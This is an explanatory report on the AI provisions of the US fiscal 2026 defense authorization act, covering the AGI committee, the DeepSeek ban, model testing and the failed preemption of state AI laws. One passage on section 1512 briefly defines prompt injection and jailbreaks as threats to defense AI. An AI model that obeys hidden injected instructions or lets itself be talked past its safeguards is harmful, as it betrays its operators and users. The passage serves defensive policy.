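# The fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act: its AI provisions and the AI measures left out

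## What is the annual defense bill, and how did the 2026 version become law?

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which Congress sets United States defense policy. President Donald Trump signed the version for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60, "the 2026 act") on December 18, 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026) counts nearly two dozen provisions on artificial intelligence in it. The act orders the Defense Department to set up a senior committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. It also bans the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from defense and intelligence systems and writes into law limits on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. Congress left out two measures that lawmakers had fought over for months. One would have overridden state AI laws. The other,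 the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries.

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A moratorium is a form of preemption that bars states from making or enforcing certain laws for a fixed period. An export license is the government's permission to ship a controlled product, such as an advanced chip, to a foreign buyer. Outbound investment is American money going into foreign companies or projects.

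### Permission to spend, and the money itself

The Defense Department (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) needs two kinds of law before it can spend. An authorization act approves programs, sets rules for them and states how much Congress is willing to have spent. An appropriations act, which different committees write, grants the legal power to spend, known as budget authority. The NDAA is an authorization act, so it provides no budget authority, as the *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains. It has still been a fairly reliable guide to later appropriations.

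The 2026 act authorizes $900.6 billion, a compromise about $8 billion above the president's request. The House had proposed $892.6 billion, close to the request, and the Senate $925.8 billion, according to Wilson (2025) in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The compromise figure was still provisional. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called it a "marker" in Breaking Defense's *Compromise NDAA released with bigger topline, funding for F/A-XX* (2025) and said the outcome would depend on the appropriators.

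Among the AI provisions, an order to form a committee or write a policy binds the Pentagon whether or not new money follows, but an authorized sum is only a ceiling until appropriators act. For example, the act authorizes $150 million a year for two years for the investment limits, roughly nine times what the Treasury Department requested in early 2024 to start such a program, as Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Only an appropriations act could provide that money for staff and offices.

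### Why other measures, and AI in particular, end up in the bill

The 2026 act was the 65th NDAA in a row, a record few other bills come close to. People in Washington call the NDAA "must-pass", meaning that Congress will pass it whatever else happens, so lawmakers try to attach measures that might not get through alone. A stand-alone bill needs committee time, floor time and usually sixty votes in the Senate. A measure inside the NDAA gets the time and votes that the larger bill gets, and a member who wants to stop it must vote against a pay raise for the troops (3.8 percent in the 2026 act). The Congressional Research Service's companion *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the NDAA as a frequent vehicle for legislation that belongs to other committees, partly because Congress enacts it so consistently.

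Some of these additions relate to security. The fiscal 2019 NDAA, for example, effectively barred the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies, including Huawei and ZTE. Others have little or no connection to security, such as the 2026 act's federal recognition of the Lumbee Tribe of North Carolina. But an addition that loses more votes than it gains endangers the rest of the bill, so the bill's managers have good reason to refuse it.

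Kraus writes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has come through the annual defense bill. A count in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* supports this. Of the 147 AI-related laws and parts of laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, 111 came from NDAAs. The method somewhat inflates the defense bill's share, since it can count each AI section of a long act separately but counts a short stand-alone law once, though the gap is still wide. The fiscal 2023 act accounts for the largest share, and lawmakers had drafted most of it before ChatGPT came out, so the practice predates the current debate over AI regulation.

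Congress makes AI policy through the NDAA mostly because other AI bills don't pass. The NDAA was Congress's only successful effort to make new AI policy in 2023, according to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023). A year later, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer worked on an AI package to attach to year-end must-pass legislation. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that they did not reach a deal and that few AI items made it into the negotiated text of the defense bill. A measure can pass as part of a must-pass bill only if the people writing the final text include it. Congress also finds it easier to instruct the Pentagon about its own software than to agree on rules for everyone else.

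### From committee to signature

The House and Senate armed services committees write separate bills in parallel, debating and amending their drafts in meetings called markups. The Senate committee held nearly all of its markups behind closed doors on July 8 and 9, 2025. The House committee met on July 15 and built its version on H.R. 3838, a bill about how the Pentagon buys weapons, which Smith and the committee's chair, Mike Rogers, had announced in June.

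The dates and votes below come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), except for the release date of the negotiated text.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Bill | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Senate Armed Services Committee approves its draft | Later S. 2296 | 26–1 |
| July 15 | House Armed Services Committee approves its draft | H.R. 3838 | 55–2 |
| September 10 | House passes its version | H.R. 3838 | 231–196 |
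| October 9 | Senate passes its version | S. 2296 | 77–20 |
| December 7 | Committee leaders release the negotiated text | S. 1071 | – |
| December 10 | House passes the negotiated text | S. 1071 | 312–112 |
| December 17 | Senate agrees to the same text | S. 1071 | 77–20 |
| December 18 | President signs | Public Law 119-60 | – |

The research service says the text was released on December 8, but The Fiscal Times' *Defense Spending Tops $900 Billion in Compromise 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports that lawmakers published it on Sunday, December 7. The committee's Democrats dated their own summary, the *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* (2025), the same day. Either way, House members had at most three days to read 3,086 pages before they voted.

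The Senate passed its own bill in October and the compromise bill in December, both by 77–20. The matching tallies are a coincidence. The compromise left out the chip-sale rule that was in the Senate's bill, so a senator's vote on one bill is poor evidence of that senator's view of the other.

The House margin grew from 35 votes to 200. *House passes NDAA with energy, environment language* (Picon, 2025) reports that Republican leaders first had to overcome a conservative revolt, and that a majority of each party then voted yes. Trump signed the bill 78 days into the fiscal year, compared with an average delay of 45 days since fiscal 1977.

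### A cemetery bill as the vehicle

The Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same text before a bill goes to the president. By December each chamber had passed its own defense bill, and the leaders put their compromise into a third bill, *S. 1071* (2025). That bill originally had a single section, which ordered the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to remove the remains of Fernando V. Cota from Fort Sam Houston National Cemetery in Texas. The Senate had passed it without objection on August 1, and it had been held at the House desk since August 8.

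On December 10 the House adopted H. Res. 936, which replaced the text of S. 1071 with the negotiated defense bill. The Congressional Record (2025) prints the resolution in full. Because the Senate had already passed S. 1071, the House could send it back as an amended Senate bill, and the Senate needed only to agree to the amendment. The leaders could have used H.R. 3838 or S. 2296 in much the same way, so the choice of bill did not affect the content. It does make the record confusing to search; for example, the bill tracker page LegiScan's *US SB1071* (2025) still has the cemetery summary above the votes on the defense act. Cota's removal also became law, according to a statement from Senator John Cornyn's office in Funeral Director Daily's *Offender to be dis-interred and removed from Fort Sam Houston National Military Cemetery*.

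### Who decides what stays in

Traditionally the House and Senate settle their differences over the NDAA in a conference committee, a formal body of members from both chambers that produces a joint report. They did not set one up for fiscal 2026, nor had they for fiscal 2022, 2023 or 2025. Instead the leaders of the two armed services committees compared the bills their chambers had passed and wrote a compromise, so a handful of people decided which provisions stayed.

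They do not have full control over provisions outside defense. When a provision falls in another committee's field, the House committee typically requires a letter during markup in which that committee's chair waives the right to review it. Without the letter, the whole bill could stall while the other committee conducts its review. Other committees also negotiate over their own matters at the end. The House and Senate intelligence committees negotiated the intelligence part of the 2026 act between themselves, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Both of the AI measures that failed fell largely to committees other than armed services, so objections from more people could affect the outcome.

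Once the text is released, members can only accept or reject it. H. Res. 936 allowed one hour of debate on the defense bill and no amendments from the floor. Opponents got a single motion to commit, a vote on sending the bill back to committee. Representative Donald Norcross used it to try to restore collective bargaining for the Defense Department's civilian employees. The House had passed that protection in September as section 1110 of its own bill, but the December text omitted it, as the union CWA (2025) complained in *The rule providing for consideration of S. 1071*. The motion failed, 209–216. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune offered five amendments himself, a routine way to fill the available amendment slots so that no one else can use them. None of the five survived to the final vote.

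Section 1110 shows how vulnerable a measure is when only one chamber has passed it. The other chamber's negotiators can refuse it or ask for something in return. The GAIN AI Act was in this position because it was in the Senate's bill but had no counterpart in the House's. When both chambers have passed a measure, negotiators usually argue about its wording, and dropping it is harder to justify. Even then, the leaders can leave it out because they are writing a new amendment.

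Negotiators can also add something that neither chamber has passed. Preemption of state AI laws would have had to enter the bill this way. Without a floor vote to point to, backers of such a measure must persuade the negotiators, and the chair of any committee with jurisdiction over the subject, within a few weeks and mostly in private. Its failure is also harder to trace, because the explanatory statement that accompanies an NDAA customarily lists, under "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", only what the negotiators dropped from the House and Senate bills.

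### The president's reservations

When presidents sign a law, they often issue a written statement listing the parts they consider unconstitutional. Trump did so in the *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), where he objected to several dozen sections. These include section 8521, the core of the investment limits, which he named twice, but none of the AI sections that the research service describes in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

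Trump raised two objections to section 8521. He listed it among provisions that "purport to require" the president to give Congress privileged material, and reserved the right to withhold that material. He also holds that Congress cannot oblige the executive branch to recommend legislation. The statement does not specify which paragraphs he objected to, but two requirements in the section's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), are likely candidates. The Treasury secretary must notify Congress within five business days of exempting an activity from the investment ban, and must send it a yearly report that includes recommendations on changing the program. Neither objection affects the Treasury's power to prohibit an investment, though Congress may learn less about how the department uses that power.

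## What does the law require of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on AI?

In most of the 2026 act's AI sections, Congress required officials to set up bodies, write policies and report back by fixed dates, but left the content of those policies largely to the Pentagon. The main exception required the department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems within 30 days.

### A committee to prepare for AGI

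Section 1535 creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (the Futures Committee). Senator Mike Rounds proposed it on July 31, 2025, as an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). Section 1626 of the Senate's defense bill contained the same idea, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes that the final version also draws on section 235 of the House bill and that it helped shape both. Because each chamber's bill had text they could use, the negotiators had little reason to drop the committee.

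The final section changes the committee's remit from the one in Rounds's bill, which defined AGI by comparison with human intelligence. It leaves AGI undefined and directs the committee to plan for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or reach AGI. The members therefore don't have to argue over whether a particular system counts, but the range of systems they must plan for will shift as AI advances. A model that was ahead of all others in December 2025 may be ordinary by the time they report.

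Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, with funding ideas such as loan guarantees. The act asks for a "risk-informed" strategy that covers oversight too. The wording in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the Emerging Technology Observatory's library of AI laws, gives the committee six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI
- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to new chip designs
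- assess how far US adversaries are pursuing AGI
- study what advanced AI in military networks would mean for commanders
- draft the strategy, including guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical and ways for people to override AI
- develop defenses against hostile use.

The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services and four under secretaries. People of this rank can settle disputes between services, but they have little time. The act gives them no staff or budget for the work and requires only one meeting every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee may meet just three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027, and warn that members may hand the job to subordinates. The committee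 continues until December 31, 2027, but has nothing to deliver after the report.

Senator Jim Banks tried to set the committee's agenda in a letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth dated March 3, 2026, which appears in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He wanted the committee to estimate the gap between Chinese and American models and to work out how the United States would detect AI development in secret data centers. He also asked whether AI that does AI research could give one country a lasting lead, and he requested a staff briefing within 60 days.

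The department had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that it had done so or that the committee had met. This is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the act does not require the department to announce either event.

### Testing the models already in use

Section 1533, which deals with present-day AI, orders the department to form a team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the Pentagon's top AI official, to write one framework for assessing the models the department uses. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles". It must also let the department rely on tests that other agencies have already done, which could save a lot of time.

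Congress set no minimum scores. Basumallik and colleagues accept that thresholds written into law would soon be outdated, but they object that phrases such as "ultimate use case-based risk" are undefined, so lawmakers will find it hard to judge whether the team has done its job.

The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the department must use it to assess every "major artificial intelligence system" by January 1, 2028. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a system is major only if it passes three tests:

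1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government rates high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm.
2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's own functions, such as personnel management.

Suppose 5,000 personnel officers use a chatbot that draws on service members' records. A breach of those records would do serious harm, so the chatbot passes all three tests and the department must assess it. If 80 officers use an AI tool to plan air strikes, the tool fails the second test, no matter how much depends on its answers. This section doesn't require the department to assess that tool, though it may choose to.

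Large chatbots easily meet the user threshold. GenAI.mil, the department's own platform for commercial chatbots, passed one million users within two months of its launch in December 2025, ExecutiveGov reported. Specialized tools with few users can fall below the threshold. Section 1533 also exempts systems that the department uses only for research or testing and has not deployed. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential roles, may have few users or still be in development. A risk-based threshold with no minimum number of users would have covered the strike planner.

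### Which Chinese AI the law bans

The statute supports Kraus's reading of section 1532, as a ban on DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder, with an instruction to consider restricting others. Other summaries describe a broader ban. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the section bans AI from any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Congressional Research Service and the law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* read it about as broadly.

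ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* contains two similar terms that are easy to confuse. One of them, "covered artificial intelligence," means AI from DeepSeek, its Chinese backer High Flyer, or any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. The Defense Department had to remove this AI by January 17, 2026, and contractors may not use it in their defense work.

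A "covered artificial intelligence company" is a much larger category. It includes any AI supplier that is based in one of the four countries, is under their unmitigated influence, or appears on one of two US government lists of restricted or military-linked firms. The law required the secretary only to "consider issuing" guidance to exclude AI from these companies that he judges a national security risk. Contractors face a ban on such AI only if he issues that guidance.

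Section 1532 therefore bars a contractor from using a DeepSeek model to write software for the Pentagon without a waiver, but it does not by itself bar the use of a model from Alibaba, a Chinese company with no such tie to DeepSeek or High Flyer. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and "mission critical functions", the last of which could be read broadly.

Intelligence agencies have a narrower rule. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604* gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write the first standards for removing the DeepSeek application and its successors from national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security.

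### Security rules and sandboxes

Two sections concern attacks on AI systems. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (ETO AGORA, 2025) gave the Defense Department until June 16, 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and jailbreaks, which get a model past its safeguards. The department also had to review its own practices, including the risks of AI software that staff use without permission, and report to Congress by August 31.

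Section 1513 extends security duties to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The secretary must write a framework and then put its requirements into procurement rules. The strictest requirements, for the most capable models, must give protection similar to that of national security systems. They cover tampering, insider threats and theft of model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). ARI lists the section among five AI policy wins in the act. Freshfields expects the duties to reach subcontractors and advises companies to prepare for False Claims Act lawsuits over false certifications of compliance.

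The same section requires the secretary, when writing the contractor rules, to weigh their security benefit against how much they would slow AI development, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update 180 days after enactment. A secretary who wants few new rules can therefore move slowly and justify the delay by citing the effect on AI development.

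To get more people to use AI, Section 1534 creates a task force on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting live systems. Congress wanted the sandboxes to suit beginners as well as experts, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025), and told the task force to streamline security approvals where it can. Basumallik and colleagues welcome the attention to training but note that the section does little to move a successful experiment into regular use.

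Supporters describe these measures differently. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* presents the virtual test environments (sandboxes) as a way to promote emerging technology. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, lists sandboxes, model assessment and the governance policy under "Human Dignity and Trust" in *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*. A sandbox can serve both purposes, and this broad appeal probably helped such sections pass with little controversy.

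### Notice of autonomous-weapon waivers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before development and again before deployment, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

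Section 1061 leaves that power unchanged but requires the secretary to tell Congress when it is used. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The weapon may already be in use by then, so lawmakers can question a waiver but are unlikely to prevent one. The section does not require a second notice if the department extends a waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to add that requirement.

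National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on June 5, 2026, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered that it be reexamined every year after that. The House and Senate committee drafts of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which Basumallik and colleagues compared in July, would add requirements in law. The House version gives the department a year to revise its policy and requires procedures that identify which human commander authorizes, supervises and can end each use of force. The Senate version prescribes a much more detailed policy with firmer minimum standards, but does not address the existing waiver process. If Congress adopted it as drafted, the department and lawmakers could dispute whether the deputy secretary may still waive the review.

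### The intelligence agencies

The intelligence part of the act has three AI sections besides the DeepSeek rule. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states. Section 6602 promotes sharing AI systems between agencies and requires each agency to track how well its systems perform, including their safety, fairness and lawfulness. Section 6603 requires testing standards proportionate to risk and applies the agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models they run on classified networks. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* also states that nothing in the new provisions authorizes an intelligence officer to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint".

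Amos Toh writes in Tech Policy Press that the agencies can use AI to uncover people's relationships, movements and political views. He warns that AI can also misread context, particularly in languages other than English, causing it to flag innocent people as threats and miss real ones. Toh describes section 6602 as a "high-level overview" of how agencies should manage such risks. ARI is more positive about the section, arguing that tracking performance creates the accountability that high-stakes uses need.

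Both have a point, but tracking creates accountability only if someone acts on a bad result, and a list of qualities to track does not set a level at which an agency must stop using a system. Section 6603 partly addresses Toh's concern about languages by including machine translation among the uses that need test standards, but it sets no deadline for writing them.

These sections are scattered through a very long act, which is one reason counts of its AI provisions differ. The subtitle on AI contains five sections, 1531 to 1535. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen provisions by including the security, weapons and intelligence sections and others elsewhere. Adding every section in which AI is merely a tool, such as those on vehicle maintenance (350) and financial auditing (1007), gives a higher count.

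### A law about care, a strategy about speed

Three weeks after Trump signed the act, Hegseth issued an AI strategy with different priorities. The memorandum, which calls the Defense Department the Department of War, describes the military's adoption of AI as "a race" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave as its users intend. He also created a Barrier Removal Board to target whatever slows the department's use of AI.

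The strategy does not override the statute, so the department must still write the section 1533 framework. But the people who write it work for Hegseth, and Congress left them wide discretion. Kraus thinks the framework may put less weight on safety than the statute's wording suggests. The strategy has already changed what the Pentagon means by "Responsible AI." The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the term now includes using models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses.

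In February 2026 the department clashed with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over contract terms, a dispute in which Directive 3000.09 figured prominently. Section 1533 does not specify whether the department should accept a supplier's limits on military use. The team's guidelines for future models could address the question, but the department was signing contracts long before the team's deadline. By May 1 the department had agreements to put technology from companies including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX on classified networks, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

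Memorandum 11 widened the gap in timing. It gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to update their procurement processes so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The section 1533 framework is due eight months later. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether or how the department would coordinate the two. If it does not, it will finish the framework too late to guide the new procurement rules, as it should have.

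Staffing is another constraint. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer heads the assessment team and the sandbox task force, and also oversees the Responsible AI program. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the program had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Its coordinating council has no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's account of GAO's findings, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing problem. The Futures Committee could lapse in the same way, although the law requires it to meet.

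The officer has also lost direct access to the deputy secretary. Since August 2025 the post has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who has a seat on the assessment team that the officer leads. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the "Super Intelligence Office" but said its mission and programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The new term does not give the committee the definition of AGI that it lacks.

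### Deadlines that have passed

The first round of deadlines had passed by early December 2026. Where the act gives a deadline as a number of days, the table's dates are calculated from December 18, 2025.

| Deadline in 2026 | Duty | Section | Disclosure that the section requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Remove DeepSeek and High Flyer AI from defense systems | 1532 | None |
| February 16 | Write first standards for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems | 6604 | None |
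| April 1 | Set up the Futures Committee | 1535 | None before the report due January 31, 2027 |
| April 1 | Set up the sandbox task force | 1534 | Briefing to Congress by August 1 |
| June 1 | Set up the model assessment team | 1533 | Briefing to Congress within 30 days |
| June 16 | Adopt an AI security policy | 1512 | Report to Congress on security practices by August 31 |
| June 16 | Report progress on contractor security | 1513 | The update itself, to Congress |

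Most of the evidence on whether the department met these dates goes to congressional committees, and the sections do not require anyone to publish it, so outsiders may not know when a briefing is late. By the next deadline, January 1, 2027, the secretary must name the offices that will lead on AI in particular fields, such as business systems. The Futures Committee's report is due 30 days later, and the deputy secretary must publish its unclassified part.

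## Why did the law not override state AI laws?

In early December 2025, Republican leaders dropped the plan to override state AI laws through the 2026 act. It was the second defeat in five months for the plan's backers, who never published a text. The leaders said that the plan lacked support and that the defense bill was a poor place for it.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt to override state AI laws came in the bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It would have broadly kept states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could still have enforced laws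 that make AI easier to develop or use.

Senate rules require a budget bill to deal with spending and revenue, so the backers tied the moratorium to broadband money. As Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) explains, the bill offered $500 million for AI development and barred states that regulated AI companies heavily from receiving it. Democrats said the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back some of the broadband program's existing $42.45 billion. If so, a state that kept its laws would risk money it was already counting on, rather than just the fairly small grant the backers described.

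The backers cut the moratorium's term to five years in search of a compromise, but the Senate struck the whole provision by 99–1. That tally overstates the opposition, because nearly every senator who had favored the moratorium must have voted to remove it. The vote shows that almost nobody wanted to defend it on the record once it was going to lose.

### The November push

Republican leaders returned to the idea of overriding state AI laws in November 2025, while the armed services leaders were writing the negotiated text. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) cites an Axios report that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Cruz circulated preemption language in the Capitol. Trump publicly called for "one Federal Standard" that month and told Congress, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill."

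A draft executive order also circulated in November. It called for the administration to challenge state AI laws through a litigation task force and withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Trump did not sign it at the time, but Congress could see from the draft what he might do if the legislation failed.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the final effort to get preemption into the bill. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Insurance Journal. The industry lobbied hardest against rules that New York and California were considering. Political money was also involved, and *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws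 from defense bill* describes a "$150 million war" over states' rights.

### What the backers proposed

Neither chamber's defense bill preempted state AI laws, and there was no agreed text to compare with the July moratorium. Adams wrote on December 2 that the precise language was unknown. Two days later, after Scalise had conceded defeat, Broadband Breakfast still could not establish what the language would have been. The ten-year figure comes from the July proposal, and no published text supports accounts that attach it to the defense bill.

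Reporters learned the provision's general outline. It would have halted state efforts to hold companies responsible for harm from AI products, and some of the proposals in circulation would have replaced those efforts with a narrow set of federal standards. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on December 2 that the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights." There were probably several versions, and the opponents' phrase "a ban on state AI laws" may have described some more accurately than others.

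The administration made its terms clearer only after the dispute, in the executive order Trump signed on December 11. The order directs his advisers to draft a preemption law that exempts state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, and each state's own purchase and use of AI. It is unclear whether the November versions had the same exceptions.

### The arguments for preemption

Supporters of overriding state laws argued mainly that complying with many different laws is costly. In his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" that burden start-ups most. This is a real problem for a small company that sells, say, a hiring tool in every state, but it is a weaker argument against state laws on the most advanced models. Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have passed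 laws with similar definitions and duties, the Future of Privacy Forum found, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues. The laws differ mostly in details, such as how quickly a company must report a serious incident.

The order also alleges that states regulate beyond their borders. Developers usually release one model nationwide, so a California rule on how to build it can affect users in Texas. But courts can strike down a state law that unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce without Congress acting first.

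Trump also cited competition with China, writing in November that without a single standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." In December, when states already had AI laws, he wrote that the United States was beating all countries. The November post was a warning about the future, so both statements can be true, but neither his posts nor the order includes an estimate of how much state laws slow American companies.

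### The arguments against it

Critics' main objection was that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the July moratorium would have replaced them with "essentially nothing." In a May 2025 letter, state attorneys general told congressional leaders that states had acted because the federal government had not. They pointed to laws against AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes and the use of algorithms to set rents. Supporters could answer that some of the November proposals included federal standards, but without a text, nobody outside the talks could judge whether those standards were an adequate substitute.

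Child safety was a particular worry. Exempting child safety laws would address part of it, but such exemptions are hard to write. The Future of Privacy Forum gives an example from a later bill that would override only state laws on developing AI models. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive. But if the law also required changes to how a company trains or tests the model, a court might decide that it regulates development and is therefore overridden.

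Some Republicans objected on grounds of states' rights. The dispute was over whether Congress should override state AI laws before it had rules of its own. Few people dispute that Congress can override state law within its constitutional powers. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who opposed the measure, said this power "rests firmly with Congress" (StateScoop, *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*, 2025).

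The objection that a defense bill was the wrong place to override state AI laws is weaker in principle, because the same act also recognized the Lumbee Tribe, a matter unrelated to defense. But including the override might have led some members to vote against the bill.

### Who opposed it

Members of both parties opposed overriding state AI laws, but Republican opposition hurt the effort most because Republicans controlled both chambers. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the November proposal "a subsidy to Big Tech." Other well-known Republicans had opposed the July moratorium: Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives. Not all of them repeated their objections in the fall. When Adams asked Sanders's office about the new proposal, it replied that she supported Trump's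 leadership on AI and also wanted to protect Americans.

Weaver and Cease report in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity, By The Numbers* that a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, citing the risks to children. More than 290 state lawmakers sent their own letter. According to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers also wrote separately, and parents joined the campaign. This source is a press release from ARI, which helped lead the opposition. It is good evidence of who signed letters, but not of how much the letters mattered.

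### Why the negotiators left it out

Three Republican leaders explained the outcome, but none said who had refused. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that leaders were looking at other options. Mike Rogers, the House Armed Services chair, said preemption had "lost its momentum" and "doesn't have enough support." Thune described both sides as "kind of dug in."

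Rogers's remark is the most useful of the three because he helped write the negotiated text. It also fits Bloomberg's report that members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted the measure. The rest of this explanation is inference. Senate Republicans could not reach the usual sixty votes alone, and House Republican leaders faced a conservative revolt even without preemption in the bill. Adding preemption, which Democrats opposed and which split Republicans, could have endangered a $900 billion bill for a provision neither chamber had approved.

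The lack of a text probably made the measure harder to pass. Undecided members could not promise to vote for something they had not read, and opponents could assume it would resemble the moratorium the Senate had just rejected. The measure's backers had only a few weeks to settle exceptions and federal standards that Congress was still debating a year later.

### An executive order instead

Trump announced a "ONE RULE" order on December 8, the day after the committee leaders released the defense bill, and signed it on December 11. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, use federal money to pressure states, and claim that existing federal rules override those laws, but it does not repeal any of them.

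The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo dated January 9, created the team of lawyers that the order called for. The department made its first known move against a state AI law on April 24, when it asked to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. The suit challenged a Colorado law that required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. The court let the government join the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

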